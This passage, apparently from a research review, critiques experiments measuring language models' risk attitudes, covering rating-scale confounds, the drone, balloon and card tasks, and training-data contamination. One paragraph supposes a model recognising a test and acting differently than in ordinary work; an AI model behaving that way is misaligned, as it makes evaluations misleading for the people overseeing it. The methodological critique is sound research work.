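The danger rating isn't a probability, and models may use the scale differently. Suppose two models both give a patient a 20% chance of collapsing and assign the same urgency, but one rates the danger at 40 and the other at 70. A rating of 40 from the second model would then describe a healthier patient, so the second model would assign less urgency at 40 than the first does. The method would classify the second model as bolder, although the two treat every patient identically. A tendency to give high ratings could easily persist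 across tasks, which would produce the same stable ranking.

Researchers could check this by asking each model to rate the danger in cases with stated probabilities. If GPT-5.2 rated a stated 20% chance of disaster much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, at least part of the ranking would come from how the models use the rating scale.

In the drone task, the model also gives its rating too late, after the flight, when it can see the number of collisions, the remaining battery and every step it took. A reckless pilot who hits several walls may then call the environment dangerous, while a careful pilot who avoids them may call the same environment safe. The first pilot will seem to have knowingly accepted more danger, even if both had the same belief before the flight. The prompt did ask for a number during the flight and showed a running risk estimate on the same 0–100 scale, but Sun and colleagues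 interpreted that number as an estimate of the wind and used the later rating to measure danger.

The measure of caution in this task is also questionable. It counts moves up or down as cautious and moves towards the goal as bold, but the wind pushes the drone sideways along the route, so moving up or down can't correct for it. The drone may only be going around a wall. Grok 4's reversal therefore appears in the task with the weakest measurements, so there is some reason to doubt the drone results before doubting that Grok 4 has a stable attitude to risk.

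The timing is better in the other tasks, but beliefs can still influence the score. Two models might both rate the market's danger at 50, while only one expects the most volatile asset to rise. That model will buy more of it and appear to like risk more. Sun and colleagues asked for each asset's recent trend but did not use the answers in their fit. In the triage task, the urgency levels have official definitions, so differences between models may partly reflect how they interpret those definitions.

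The six models' scores fell within a narrow part of the human range. The researchers suggest that training from human feedback pulled the models towards an average attitude. But each model had 100 trials per task, while people had at most 15 minutes, so the human scores probably contain more noise. That noise would make people's attitudes look more varied than the models' even if they were not.

### Models that already know the game

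The balloon task may appear in a language model's training data, whereas people usually first encounter it in a laboratory. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, gives both the rule for bursts and the best strategy, which is to collect at 64 pumps. A model that recognises the task may therefore be able to recall the odds even when the prompt does not state them.

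A language model may also have learned how people play. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model of human behaviour whose training data include almost 1.5 million balloon choices by 1,331 people, written out as text, as well as rounds of the card game. A general-purpose model trained on similar text might stop at around 30 pumps because people do. Its stopping point would then be weak evidence of its own belief or attitude to risk.

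If the prompt gives no range and no history, a model that answers exactly 64 is probably recalling the number. When the prompt does state the odds, an experimenter can use an unfamiliar range, such as burst points from 1 to 150, where a risk-neutral player should stop at 75 and Ann at 50. A model that still answers 64 is probably repeating the published solution, and one that answers 30 may be copying people.

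Even with a new range, a model that has learned from the literature that researchers treat the highest average payoff as the right answer might calculate 75 because it has recognised a test, then behave more cautiously when the same choice comes up in ordinary work. Pleskac's fishing game keeps the structure but changes the story, and a capable model could recognise the structure too. It would help to ask the model in a separate context whether the prompt resembles a known experiment, and to compare the runs where it answers yes with those where it answers no.

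Kocielnik and colleagues built one set of directions from texts that named "the Columbia Card Task", so those directions may include what the models had learned about the task in training. Lee and colleagues' prompts placed the slot machine in a casino, where most people expect to lose, so even when the odds weren't stated, the setting gave some indication that the game was unfavourable.

### Which tests researchers have run

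Researchers have tried several parts of a design that could separate belief from risk attitude, but with different models and different games. The last column of the table below includes the tests with medical cases, forecasts and single gambles.

| Test | In these sequential gambles | In other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with hidden odds | Balloons, slot machines, drone | Triage, investment, past payoffs |
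| Choices with stated odds | Cards and some slot machines, but not balloons | Single gambles and bets on coloured boxes |
| Adding the odds to the same prompt | Slot machines | Medical cases |
| Asking for the probability of a loss in a separate context | No | Medical cases and forecasts, asking for the probability of the event |
| Matching an event to a stated chance of the same prize | No | No |
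| Matching the opposite event as well | No | No |
| Changing the prize for a burst | No | Only loosely, in gambles where the worse outcome still pays |

Experiments with stated odds give the clearest evidence about attitudes to risk, but they have mostly used one-off choices. When Mikaelson and colleagues let the tokens steer a model's future answers, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by 1.06 tokens, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed. Neither their coin flips nor Li and colleagues' coloured boxes had a pot that grew with each step and could be lost.

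The missing balloon tests would be easy to run on a model, because fresh copies of it can answer the belief questions and play with and without being told the odds. Offering $1 for a burst would distinguish Ann from Wanda once they know the odds. That offer takes only one more sentence in the prompt, but none of these studies has tried it on a model.
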